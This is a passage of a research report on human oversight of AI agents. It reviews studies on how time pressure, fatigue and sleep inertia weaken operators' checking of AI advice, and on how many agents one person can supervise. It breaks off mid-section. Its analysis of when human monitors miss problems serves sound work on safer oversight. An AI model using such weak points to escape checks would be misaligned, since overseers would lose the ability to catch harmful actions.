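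People also switch to simpler methods. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. One participant normally looked for typos and missing punctuation, but wrote of the timed rounds, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Those rounds had a 30-second limit, about as long as people took without one, but participants finished in 20 seconds on average, so they gave up more checking than the deadline required.

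A third effect, which psychologists call anchoring, can occur even if the operator hasn't decided to trust the tool. People who see a figure or an answer early tend to start from it and adjust. Adjusting takes effort, and people under time pressure may stop sooner. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that an AI recommendation works as an anchor in this way. An operator who reads "probably harmless" before opening a log may therefore end up closer to that verdict when there is no time to reconsider it.

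### Relying more and deciding worse

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and none of them shows by itself whether people decided well. For numerical judgements, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first estimates 20%, the tool gives 40% and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5, whether the true figure is 40% or 10%. Another measure, overreliance, is the share of the tool's wrong answers that people accept. It counts the harm from reliance but not the cases where the tool corrected someone's mistake.

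A simple example shows how heavier reliance can help or harm. Suppose an operator has 100 alerts and must decide for each one whether to stop the process. Working alone, the operator would get 80 right with enough time and 65 in a hurry. For some share of the alerts, *r*, the operator accepts the tool's recommendation without looking, and judges the rest alone. If the tool is right with probability *t* and the operator with probability *h*, then

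share of correct decisions = r × t + (1 − r) × h

| Correct decisions out of 100 | Tool that is right 90% of the time | Tool that is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, accepts 40 recommendations unread | 84 | 70 |
| In a hurry, still accepts 40 | 75 | 61 |
| In a hurry, accepts 60 | 80 | 59 |

Hurry alone reduces the number of correct decisions by nine with either tool. Relying more on the tool then adds back five if the tool is good, and removes two more if it is poor. The change is always the increase in reliance (*r*) multiplied by (t − h), so heavier reliance helps when the tool is more accurate than the hurried operator and harms when it is less accurate.

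The formula assumes that the operator accepts recommendations at random. People who accept advice mainly on the cases they find hard will do better than the formula predicts, unless the tool is also less accurate on those cases. The formula also weights all mistakes equally. A tool that is right 90% of the time could make all its errors by clearing harmful processes, and relying on it more would then raise the operator's score while making the incident worse.

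### What happened when the tool was good, and when it wasn't

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, found the pattern in the table. People looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automatic aid, and the researchers varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. Their performance benefited when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it was not. The researchers suggested that time pressure might stop people from ignoring a very good tool. Using time pressure this way would be risky for an operator, because somebody would have to know beforehand that the tool was good enough to rely on.

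Swaroop and colleagues have the clearest figures. In their main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through logical rules for each one. The AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its average score was 0.70, counting a second-best medicine as half a point. Half the participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, though nothing happened if they overran.

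| | Average score, no clock | Average score, clock | Followed flawed advice, no clock | Followed flawed advice, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.66 | 0.51 | | |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

When hurried, people who saw the advice first followed 59% of its flawed advice, up from 41%, yet their score barely fell. Time pressure lowered the scores of people without an adviser by 0.15. The adviser was much better than a hurried person working alone, so following it made up for most of the harm, including the harm from following it when it was wrong. The rise in flawed advice followed would, on its own, suggest that hurried people did badly with the tool, while the scores alone would hide how often they followed it when it was wrong.

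In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the pictures disappeared, participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and could then change their own. The researchers told them, correctly, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after participants saw the system's answers, and the gain was largest when the faces had been shown for two seconds. But in every condition participants did worse than the system would have done alone, so they must have overruled it many times when it was right.

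Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of face pairs after two seconds and 14.8% after ten. Hua and colleagues point out that some of this difference would arise even if people relied on the system equally in both conditions. Hurried first answers were wrong more often, so the system disagreed with them more often and people had more occasions to switch. When the system was wrong, its advice cut participants' accuracy by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten. This difference could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors in each condition. In an earlier experiment with easier faces, Hua and colleagues found the same pattern but no statistically significant effect.

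Participants in this experiment could not look at the faces again after hearing the advice. An operator can usually reopen a log, which makes it easier to catch a wrong recommendation if there is time.

### Experts with ten seconds

Most of these participants were volunteers with no training in the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Laboratories use this percentage to help decide whether a genetic test will be reliable. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

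The average weight that the experts gave to the AI's estimate rose slightly, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up, on average, about one percentage point closer to the AI when hurried. Some of the rise may not reflect greater reliance. The experts had given their first answers two weeks earlier, and the version of the measure that Rosbach and colleagues used counts any movement from those answers, in either direction. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, the measure would rise a little even if the experts ignored the AI.

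When the experts worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 points without a countdown and 15.3 points with one. When they used the AI, the average errors were 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 points with it. The AI improved their estimates overall and may have reduced the effect of the countdown, but the experiment was too small to establish that reduction.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert who had been on the right side of an important threshold (25% tumour cells) moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. The mistakes in these cases were larger under time pressure, 27.8 points from the truth instead of 19.4, and they conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. With only 19 widely varying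 cases in each condition, the difference in size could easily be chance, and a moderate change in frequency could have gone undetected.

A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports that reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. It covers the same number of judgements with the same average confidence, so it is almost certainly another analysis of the same experiment, not independent confirmation.

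Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided answers, relied on the AI less. People who felt confident with the AI's help relied on it more, so confidence that comes with the tool's answer is a poor sign that someone has checked it.

### Whether the advice comes first or second

If people are swayed by whatever they see first, they should do better when they form a view before seeing the tool's. The evidence partly supports this. Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, alone or with an automatic tool of high or low reliability. When the tool's advice came before the person's inspection, the shorter time reduced performance as much with the tool as without it. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time reduced performance only for people working alone. Even so, people and the tool together mostly did worse than the tool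 alone.

In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people who gave their own answer first followed less of the flawed advice (44% instead of 59%), but they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. Their average scores were almost the same. An operator with a long queue who slowed down this much would read about a quarter fewer items in the same time, and the harm from the unread items may outweigh the benefit of following less bad advice.

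Answering before seeing the AI's advice seemed to help some people much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how often they followed flawed advice. In the half that followed it more often, hurried people scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about as well either way and finished faster when they saw the advice first. These comparisons were exploratory, but people's tendency to follow flawed advice was fairly stable within a session, so a company could in principle find out which of its operators need to answer first, despite the extra time.

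Urgency can also make people rely less on the tool. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to look at a problem from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the advice. As Swaroop and colleagues summarise the results, less time to look did not consistently raise reliance, and less time to reconsider usually lowered it. People who already have an answer and no time to rethink it tend to keep it, which fits anchoring, with their own first answer as the anchor. An operator who has decided that a process is harmless may be as hard to persuade otherwise in the last minute as one who read the tool's verdict first.

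### Showing the tool's reasoning

Showing a tool's reasoning can help hurried operators judge its recommendations, but it may not make up for the lost time. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a task in which people sent uninhabited vehicles on missions. A tool recommended a vehicle, and people had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. With 12 seconds, they judged the recommendations less accurately and found the work harder. Showing more of the tool's reasoning improved their accuracy and their trust in the tool, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline, perhaps because people need time to read explanations.

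The kind of explanation also matters. Haduong and Smith gave some participants only the AI's verdict, some the verdict with the influential words highlighted, and some the verdict with a short justification written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote the justifications after the verdicts were made and could have defended either verdict. The researchers measured how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who were right rejected wrong advice. Under the time limit, both rates fell in the two groups that saw explanations.

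A better reading of this is that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad, though Haduong and Smith read it as people relying on the AI more. If people had simply followed the AI more often, they would also have switched to correct advice more often, but they did so less often. The AI was right on only half of the reviews they saw, so following it more could not have helped them anyway. The changes were also small and uneven. In the researchers' statistical models, the type of pressure predicted people's accuracy but neither measure of reliance.

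Shorter messages sometimes help operators more. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch 24 changing numbers from four drones in scenes of about 17 seconds, while a voice warned them of problems. One version named every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of time. The other left out what listeners already knew from a briefing and used the time saved to mention something else. People who heard the second version detected more problems, and did so sooner, without reporting a heavier mental load.

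The gain was largest when the briefing had covered few of the coming problems, because the voice then had more new information to give. The two versions also mentioned different problems, so they differed in more than length. The second version depended on knowing exactly what each listener had heard in the briefing. A company's monitoring tool would have to estimate what an operator already knows, and if it wrongly assumed the operator knew about a problem, it would leave out information the operator needed.

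### Pressure from rewards and losses

Operators are also under pressure because their decisions matter to their employer and perhaps to their career. Haduong and Smith simulated this pressure with money. People earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and in some rounds they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The threat of a loss made them spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, whereas a deadline makes people faster.

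The extra care did little for people facing a loss, and overall accuracy hardly changed in any group. With the written justifications, they became slightly worse both at taking correct advice and at resisting wrong advice. With the highlighted words, they took correct advice more often and resisted wrong advice as well as before. With no explanation, they resisted wrong advice less often. This may be because people do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and extra time alone can't give them that skill.

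Paying people for correct answers had a better effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). They declined to answer more often, asked for AI advice much less often, and got more answers right when advice was present. In a further experiment, 853 people could not choose whether they received advice, and payment still improved their accuracy when they had it. So stakes can make people more careful with advice, if they know enough to benefit from being careful.

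Neither experiment combined a threatened loss with a deadline, although an operator in an incident usually faces both. Threatened losses slow people down and deadlines speed them up, so their combined effect is hard to predict. How bad it is to wrongly stop a system, relative to wrongly leaving it running, probably matters more than the overall size of the stakes. An operator who expects blame for stopping an expensive training job, but none for leaving it alone, has a reason to accept a tool's judgment that the job is harmless and to question its advice to stop.

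### From seconds to hours

Incidents last longer than any of these decisions, but two experiments come closer to their length. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a small web application with whatever AI tools they liked. A language model used screen recordings to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, and what share of those steps the AI had saved. The estimated share was 45% for developers with one hour and 31% for those with four. Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their exchanges with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four, and they rejected it less often.

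These figures are less independent than they look, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed, based on earlier research, that hurry increases reliance, and used the two time limits to check that their new measure detected this effect. Simpler measures, such as the amount of code that came from AI, didn't clearly separate the groups. The score also measures how much work people handed over, not whether they were wrong to do so.

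Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, measured the quality of people's essays. They asked 393 people to read seven documents, some unreliable, about a polluted water supply and to write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could question an AI chatbot about the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or not at all.

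| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best when they had the chatbot from the start. Among people given 30 minutes, those who started without it tended to do better, though the differences among the four groups were small enough to be chance. People who had the chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes. With 30 minutes, people who had it throughout also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it, which could matter to an operator who has to brief a colleague afterwards.

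The 10-minute result shows a limit to the advice to form a view before consulting the tool. In the luggage experiment, people could form some view of an X-ray in 4.5 seconds. But people can't form much of a view of seven documents in under seven minutes while also writing an essay, and many people with the late chatbot found that it came too late to use. An operator who opens a long log with only a few minutes to read it is closer to the essay writers' situation, and is probably better off starting with a summary, provided the summary is accurate.

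Parts of an incident resemble the laboratory experiments. The operator in the earlier example, with 67 alerts and twenty minutes, has about 18 seconds for each, roughly midway between the two deadlines that Tatasciore and Loft used. It's reasonable to expect such an operator to look at less, stay closer to whatever verdict comes first, and catch fewer of the tool's mistakes. The size of these effects is much less certain, because it varied between tasks, even among the short ones.

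Laboratory studies may make reliance look safer than it is. The simulated tools had the same accuracy throughout the session, whereas an incident is more likely than routine work to involve something that a monitoring tool's makers didn't foresee. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system trained on one collection of images, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the more varied images in their experiment. Heavier reliance helps only while the tool is more accurate than the hurried person, and during an unfamiliar incident the tool may lose that advantage without any sign on the screen.

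The experiments also differed from real work in using a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in clinics comes from the number of cases waiting. The pressure that reporters described at OpenAI was about release dates and lasted months. Pressure of that kind may affect which alerts people pursue at all, but none of these experiments tested that.

Finally, people may keep rushing after the time pressure ends. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work both with and without time pressure, switching every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, they kept up much the same fast pace after it was removed. If operators behave like this, habits from the first frantic minutes of an incident could carry over into the calmer hours, when there is time to check again and somebody has to decide whether it is safe to restart.

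## What does fatigue change?

"Fatigue" covers at least three problems. The first is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in which an operator who has watched a quiet list of sessions for an hour tends to notice less than at the start. The second is lost or broken sleep. Incidents can run through the night, so an operator may have been awake for twenty hours or woken by a page two minutes ago. The third is decision fatigue, a popular theory that making decisions wears people out, so that an operator who has already judged two hundred alerts will judge the next one worse. The evidence for decision fatigue is much weaker than the evidence for the other two.

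### Noticing less as a watch goes on

During the Second World War, British airmen searched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that these trained, well-motivated observers missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

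In the test that Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored accuracy completely.

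Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone message while they watched the dial. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when, after an hour, a caller urged them to try harder. Telling others beforehand to expect more signals at a certain point made no difference. An operator who watches one screen while listening for a page resembles the people waiting for the telephone, although nobody has tested that comparison.

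In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. It was steeper when events came quickly, even if the share of events that mattered stayed the same. Irregular timing also made people perform worse, apparently because they couldn't rest between events. AI agents' activity is often both fast and irregular. The effect of watching many agents at once is less clear. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout.

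*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that monitoring is mentally demanding, contrary to the earlier view that people's performance declined because the task was dull and undemanding. People rate the mental workload of monitoring as high, and higher still when the task demands more. Ultrasound measurements show that blood flow in the brain changes as performance falls. People also finish a watch less engaged and more distressed than they began it, especially after difficult tasks. An organisation is therefore probably wrong to treat watching a screen as a rest between other tasks.

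Researchers still disagree about what declines over a long watch. People's sensitivity may fall, or their decision criterion may become stricter, as it does when targets are rare. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this disagreement to two 1963 papers that reached opposite conclusions. They also raise a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither signals nor false alarms, and the usual statistics make that hard to distinguish from a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

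The remedy would depend on why vigilance declines during long watches. If the work uses up a limited mental resource, operators need rest. If their minds wander, more interesting work might help as much. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) report two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline, and conclude that no single theory explains it.

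The decline may be smaller in real work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists who examined breast X-rays from more than a million women in England. The specialists set their own pace and breaks. They detected cancer as well at the 200th case since their last break as at the start. For most of them, reaching that case took more than two hours of work. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening, so the result isn't just an effect of leaving out missed cancers.

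The specialists sped up during a session, from 74 seconds on each woman's X-rays at the start to 55 seconds at the 200th case. The share of women they called back for more tests also fell, from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists became stricter about what counted as suspicious. They missed few extra cancers as a result because they had started by calling back many women with only slight signs. In a similar Norwegian programme, cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms by 19%.

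Working through a review queue at one's own pace is more like breast screening than Mackworth's clock. Live monitoring is more like the clock, because the operator has to catch something before it passes. Answering approval prompts falls somewhere between the two, and Anthropic's testers seemed to do worse at it late in a session.

### Using a decision aid after a night without sleep

In a German experiment published in 2011, 32 engineering students relied less on an automated aid when they were tired, although fatigue might be expected to make people lean on a tool to save effort. The students supervised a simulated life-support system in which valves leaked and gauges drifted. An alarm announced every fault, and the aid then gave a diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. Each student worked one session during the day and another from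 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake.

The researchers warned the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid was right every time until near the end of each student's second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Half of the students received the wrong diagnosis during the day and the other half at night.

| | Day | Night |
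|---|---|---|
| Average sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Time before acting on a diagnosis | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings looked up | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Students performed worse at night in several ways. Oxygen stayed outside its safe range for longer during faults. Students were slower to answer a routine request to confirm a communication link, and they slowed further as the night went on. They also found the work harder. Students whose aid carried out the repairs fixed faults as quickly at night as by day, but they struggled much more at night once the researchers took the aid away. Students still diagnosed as many faults correctly at night as by day, and they recorded carbon dioxide levels just as punctually.

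The tired students kept up the main task and its checks, but this took more effort and they did worse on the smaller jobs. The difference in how many people followed the wrong diagnosis is striking, but each group had only 16 people, and each person faced only one such error. The students also knew that they were tired, had recently been warned and had little other work. The researchers suggest that checking may have helped them to stay awake. An operator with 40 sessions open at 5 a.m. has less capacity for extra checks. In an earlier experiment without such an aid, sleep-deprived people supervising a similar system also kept up the main task but gathered information in less demanding ways.

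Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, found something similar in military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. They analysed results from 36 people who searched sonar images at intervals over about 24 hours awake. An imperfect tool circled possible targets. With the tool, participants found about 79% of the main targets when rested and 78% in the last session, when they were fighting sleep. They didn't accept more of the tool's false alarms when tired, either.

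Participants did get worse at judging their own accuracy. When we compare one of a participant's correct detections with one of their false alarms, rested participants were more confident in the correct one about 75% of the time. By the last session this had fallen to about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Their confidence in correct detections stayed the same, but they became more confident in their mistakes. They also trusted the tool less, although it worked exactly as before.

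Smith and colleagues did not test tired participants without the tool, so something other than the tool may have kept participants' detection steady. Practice may also have helped, since the last session was each person's fourth. Participants' confidence still became less accurate, which is a concern because operators use confidence to decide what to recheck and when to call someone.

### Working at night and waking to a page

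Night work most clearly impairs performance on simple tests of alertness. Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, tested 20 sleep-laboratory technicians before and after a 12-hour night shift. Their reactions were 13% slower afterwards, and they had 425% more lapses of attention. Lapses were probably rare before the shift, which would make the percentage increase large, but a lapse can make someone miss a brief signal.

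Fatigue sometimes affects skilled work less. Experienced oil refinery operators did a simulated plant task about as well after one night of roughly three and a half hours' sleep, according to *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review of research. In *Sleepiness among personnel in the Norwegian Air Ambulance Service*, crews felt sleepiest at midnight, but their reaction times didn't worsen over a week on duty. These studies are small enough to miss a moderate decline, and the crews' sleepiness was mild. Routine performance may also be a poor guide to performance in an incident, because incidents seldom stay the same for long. In *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, Ferguson reports a Washington State University experiment suggesting that people who have gone without sleep find it hard to adapt to the unexpected.

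Being woken causes a separate problem called sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and poor thinking that happens even after a full night's sleep. It is worst in the first moments and typically clears in 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, though some studies have found effects lasting two hours. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* lists three things that make it worse: waking between about 3 a.m. and 5 a.m., waking from deep sleep, and having slept too little beforehand. An operator paged at 4 a.m. can easily face all three.

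Sleep inertia impairs complex decisions as well as reaction times. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes a study in which junior officers woken early in the morning for a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than a daytime group. But sleep inertia doesn't make every error more likely. In the paper's own experiment, people woken at night did not stick more closely to the first figure they saw.

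People can also answer a page without fully waking. A firefighter quoted in *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* remembered pressing a pager's button and going "straight back to sleep again". A paging system that stops calling once somebody presses a button would record this as a prompt response.

### Whether making decisions wears out judgement

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported on more than a thousand rulings by eight judges. Prisoners had about a 65% chance of a favourable ruling at the start of each session. The chance fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving prisoners where they are.

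This interpretation assumes that the order of cases had nothing to do with their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this in the same year. They found that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Suppose a board releases 40% of prisoners with a lawyer and 10% of those without, and always hears the prisoners with lawyers first. Its release rate will drop from 40% to 10% in every session and recover after every break, even if the judges never tire. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they took lawyers into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner added that favourable rulings took longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce some of the decline.

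The critics haven't ruled out that judges tire, but the original figures almost certainly overstate the effect. Researchers have since reported similar patterns elsewhere, such as doctors prescribing more antibiotics as a shift goes on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings. The forecasts were less accurate when analysts had issued many in a day. That could be fatigue, but analysts on a busy day also have less time for each forecast.

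To avoid these problems, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers published their predictions and methods before they had the data. They predicted that fatigued nurses would more often give their own most common rating for that type of complaint, and would give higher urgency ratings because these are the safe choice.

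The researchers mainly compared nurses in the early afternoon, when shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for six and a half hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had just started. Calls reached both groups in an essentially random order, so neither group got harder cases. The two groups rated callers almost identically. The researchers also compared calls just before and after a break, and found small differences in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

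Different people call at midnight than during the day, and other clinics have closed by then. A less careful analysis of the same calls would have ignored this and seemed to support the theory, because nurses gave the highest rating to about 15% of calls at 8 a.m., 19% at 6 p.m. and 21% at midnight.

Andersson and colleagues' full dataset is huge, but their main comparisons used fewer than 10,000 calls each. They inferred fatigue from hours and calls rather than asking nurses how tired they were. They also measured whether ratings shifted, not whether they were right, so they couldn't have detected an increase in mistakes in both directions. Even so, their study is stronger evidence than the parole study, and it counts against the idea that a few hours of making decisions reliably distorts judgement.

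Evidence of a vigilance decrement doesn't support decision fatigue either. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that the theory that keeping watch drains mental resources refers to specific resources, not a general store of willpower.

### On-call operators

No published study appears to have measured how operators of AI agents perform on a night shift, after being woken by a page, or over a watch of several hours. Any claim about how fatigue affects them is therefore an inference from studies of nurses, students, soldiers and radiologists.

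The inference is fairly safe for someone who has just been woken by a page. If an operator is woken at 4 a.m., sleep inertia may last for most or all of the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives staff to rule out a real problem before they pause an activity. The rule suits a newly woken operator quite well, because pausing a process takes less thought than diagnosing it. Letting the process continue is riskier, because the operator may not yet be fit to judge whether there is a real problem. Restarting a system carries a similar risk and can usually wait until morning.

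Repeated pages make sleep inertia worse, because each one can bring a new spell and the sleep lost to earlier pages makes the next spell more severe. An operator who is paged three times in a night loses three hours of sleep if each page takes half an hour to deal with and it takes another half hour to fall asleep again. If most of those pages are false alarms, the operator also has reason to answer the next one more slowly, as nurses with alarm fatigue seem to do.

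Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, about how the company keeps its services running, sets one of the few numerical limits: an on-call engineer should handle at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift. Finding the cause of an incident, fixing it and writing it up takes about six hours on average. The book also recommends splitting the work between teams in different time zones so that nobody works nights. These figures come from Google's experience, not from experiments on fatigue. If the 509 alerts in the earlier example arrived in one day, each 12-hour shift would get about 255. Many of those might share a cause and count as one incident, but someone would have to stay awake to work that out.

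Handing over to a colleague solves the sleep problem, but the colleague hasn't seen the incident develop and depends on what the tired operator passes on. If tired operators become more confident in their mistakes, as Smith and colleagues found, a note that a process is "almost certainly harmless" deserves less weight if it was written at 7 a.m. than if it was written the evening before. The evidence behind the note, such as which logs the operator did and didn't read, is more useful.

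A fresh reviewer may also need less evidence to act. The breast-screening specialists called back more women after a long break than after a short one, so an operator starting a shift may stop processes that the previous operator would have left running. Their decisions may look inconsistent, but the change of shift also gives doubtful cases a second look.

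## How should a long list of running processes be triaged?

Triage means quickly sorting many items by how soon each needs attention. It starts with an estimate of how many running processes the people on duty can handle, because even a well-rested operator can read only a limited number of logs in half an hour.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for this. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

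fan-out = (time a robot works acceptably on its own ÷ time a person needs to attend to it) + 1

Suppose an AI agent works alone for 20 minutes, then needs four minutes of an operator's attention. In those 20 minutes the operator has time for five other agents, so the fan-out is six. If the agent needs help after only eight minutes, the fan-out is three.

Fan-out depends on the operator as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its time alone and lowers the fan-out. A higher fan-out also doesn't always mean better performance, since a slower robot takes longer to need new instructions and so has a higher fan-out while getting less done. A robot's time alone ends when its progress drops, but an AI agent can make excellent progress while doing something harmful. The number of agents an operator can keep safe may therefore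 be much smaller than the fan-out, which estimates how many they can keep productive.

The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so when two machines need help together, one has to wait. A machine also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They added these waits to the attention time:

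fan-out = time alone ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example also waits six minutes before the operator gets to it, the fan-out falls from six to three.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people, most with some pilot training, supervise four simulated military drones. Once an operator turned to a drone with a problem, solving it took 82 seconds on average. Drones waited 35 seconds when they had to queue and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed their problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator.

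The 36% cut came from the most automated version, where the drones acted on their own unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the software suggested schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the long unnoticed waits suggest that showing operators clearly when an agent needs attention could increase their capacity more than helping them read faster.

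Queues grow quickly when operators are nearly fully occupied. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling what AI agents may do, estimates the waits with standard queueing mathematics. For one operator, if requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the formula simplifies to

average wait = review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With four-minute reviews, a request waits four minutes on average when the operator is busy half the time, nine minutes at 70%, 36 minutes at 90% and 76 minutes at 95%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A simulation of several operators sharing a group of robots, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, similarly suggested that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

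A low average load doesn't guarantee short waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that one person helping ten robots learn physical tasks would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, but warned that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be. AI agents running the same model on the same task may well go wrong at the same time, so an operator can suddenly have dozens of problems to handle after a quiet week.

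In practice, people supervise few agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run several coding sessions. Participants most often ran three at a time, and the most each had run was usually between three and eight. One also sent small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Similarly, *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reported that the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, although the limit depends heavily on the task.

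The developers mostly stepped in when a session finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unusually long. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most often. Long and colleagues built a dashboard to make these signs visible and tested it with 16 developers. With it, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and ran about one more agent at once at their busiest. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

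### When sending more to a person catches less

If a reviewer checks every item equally well, each extra item sent for review can only help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who gets worse as the number of items grows:

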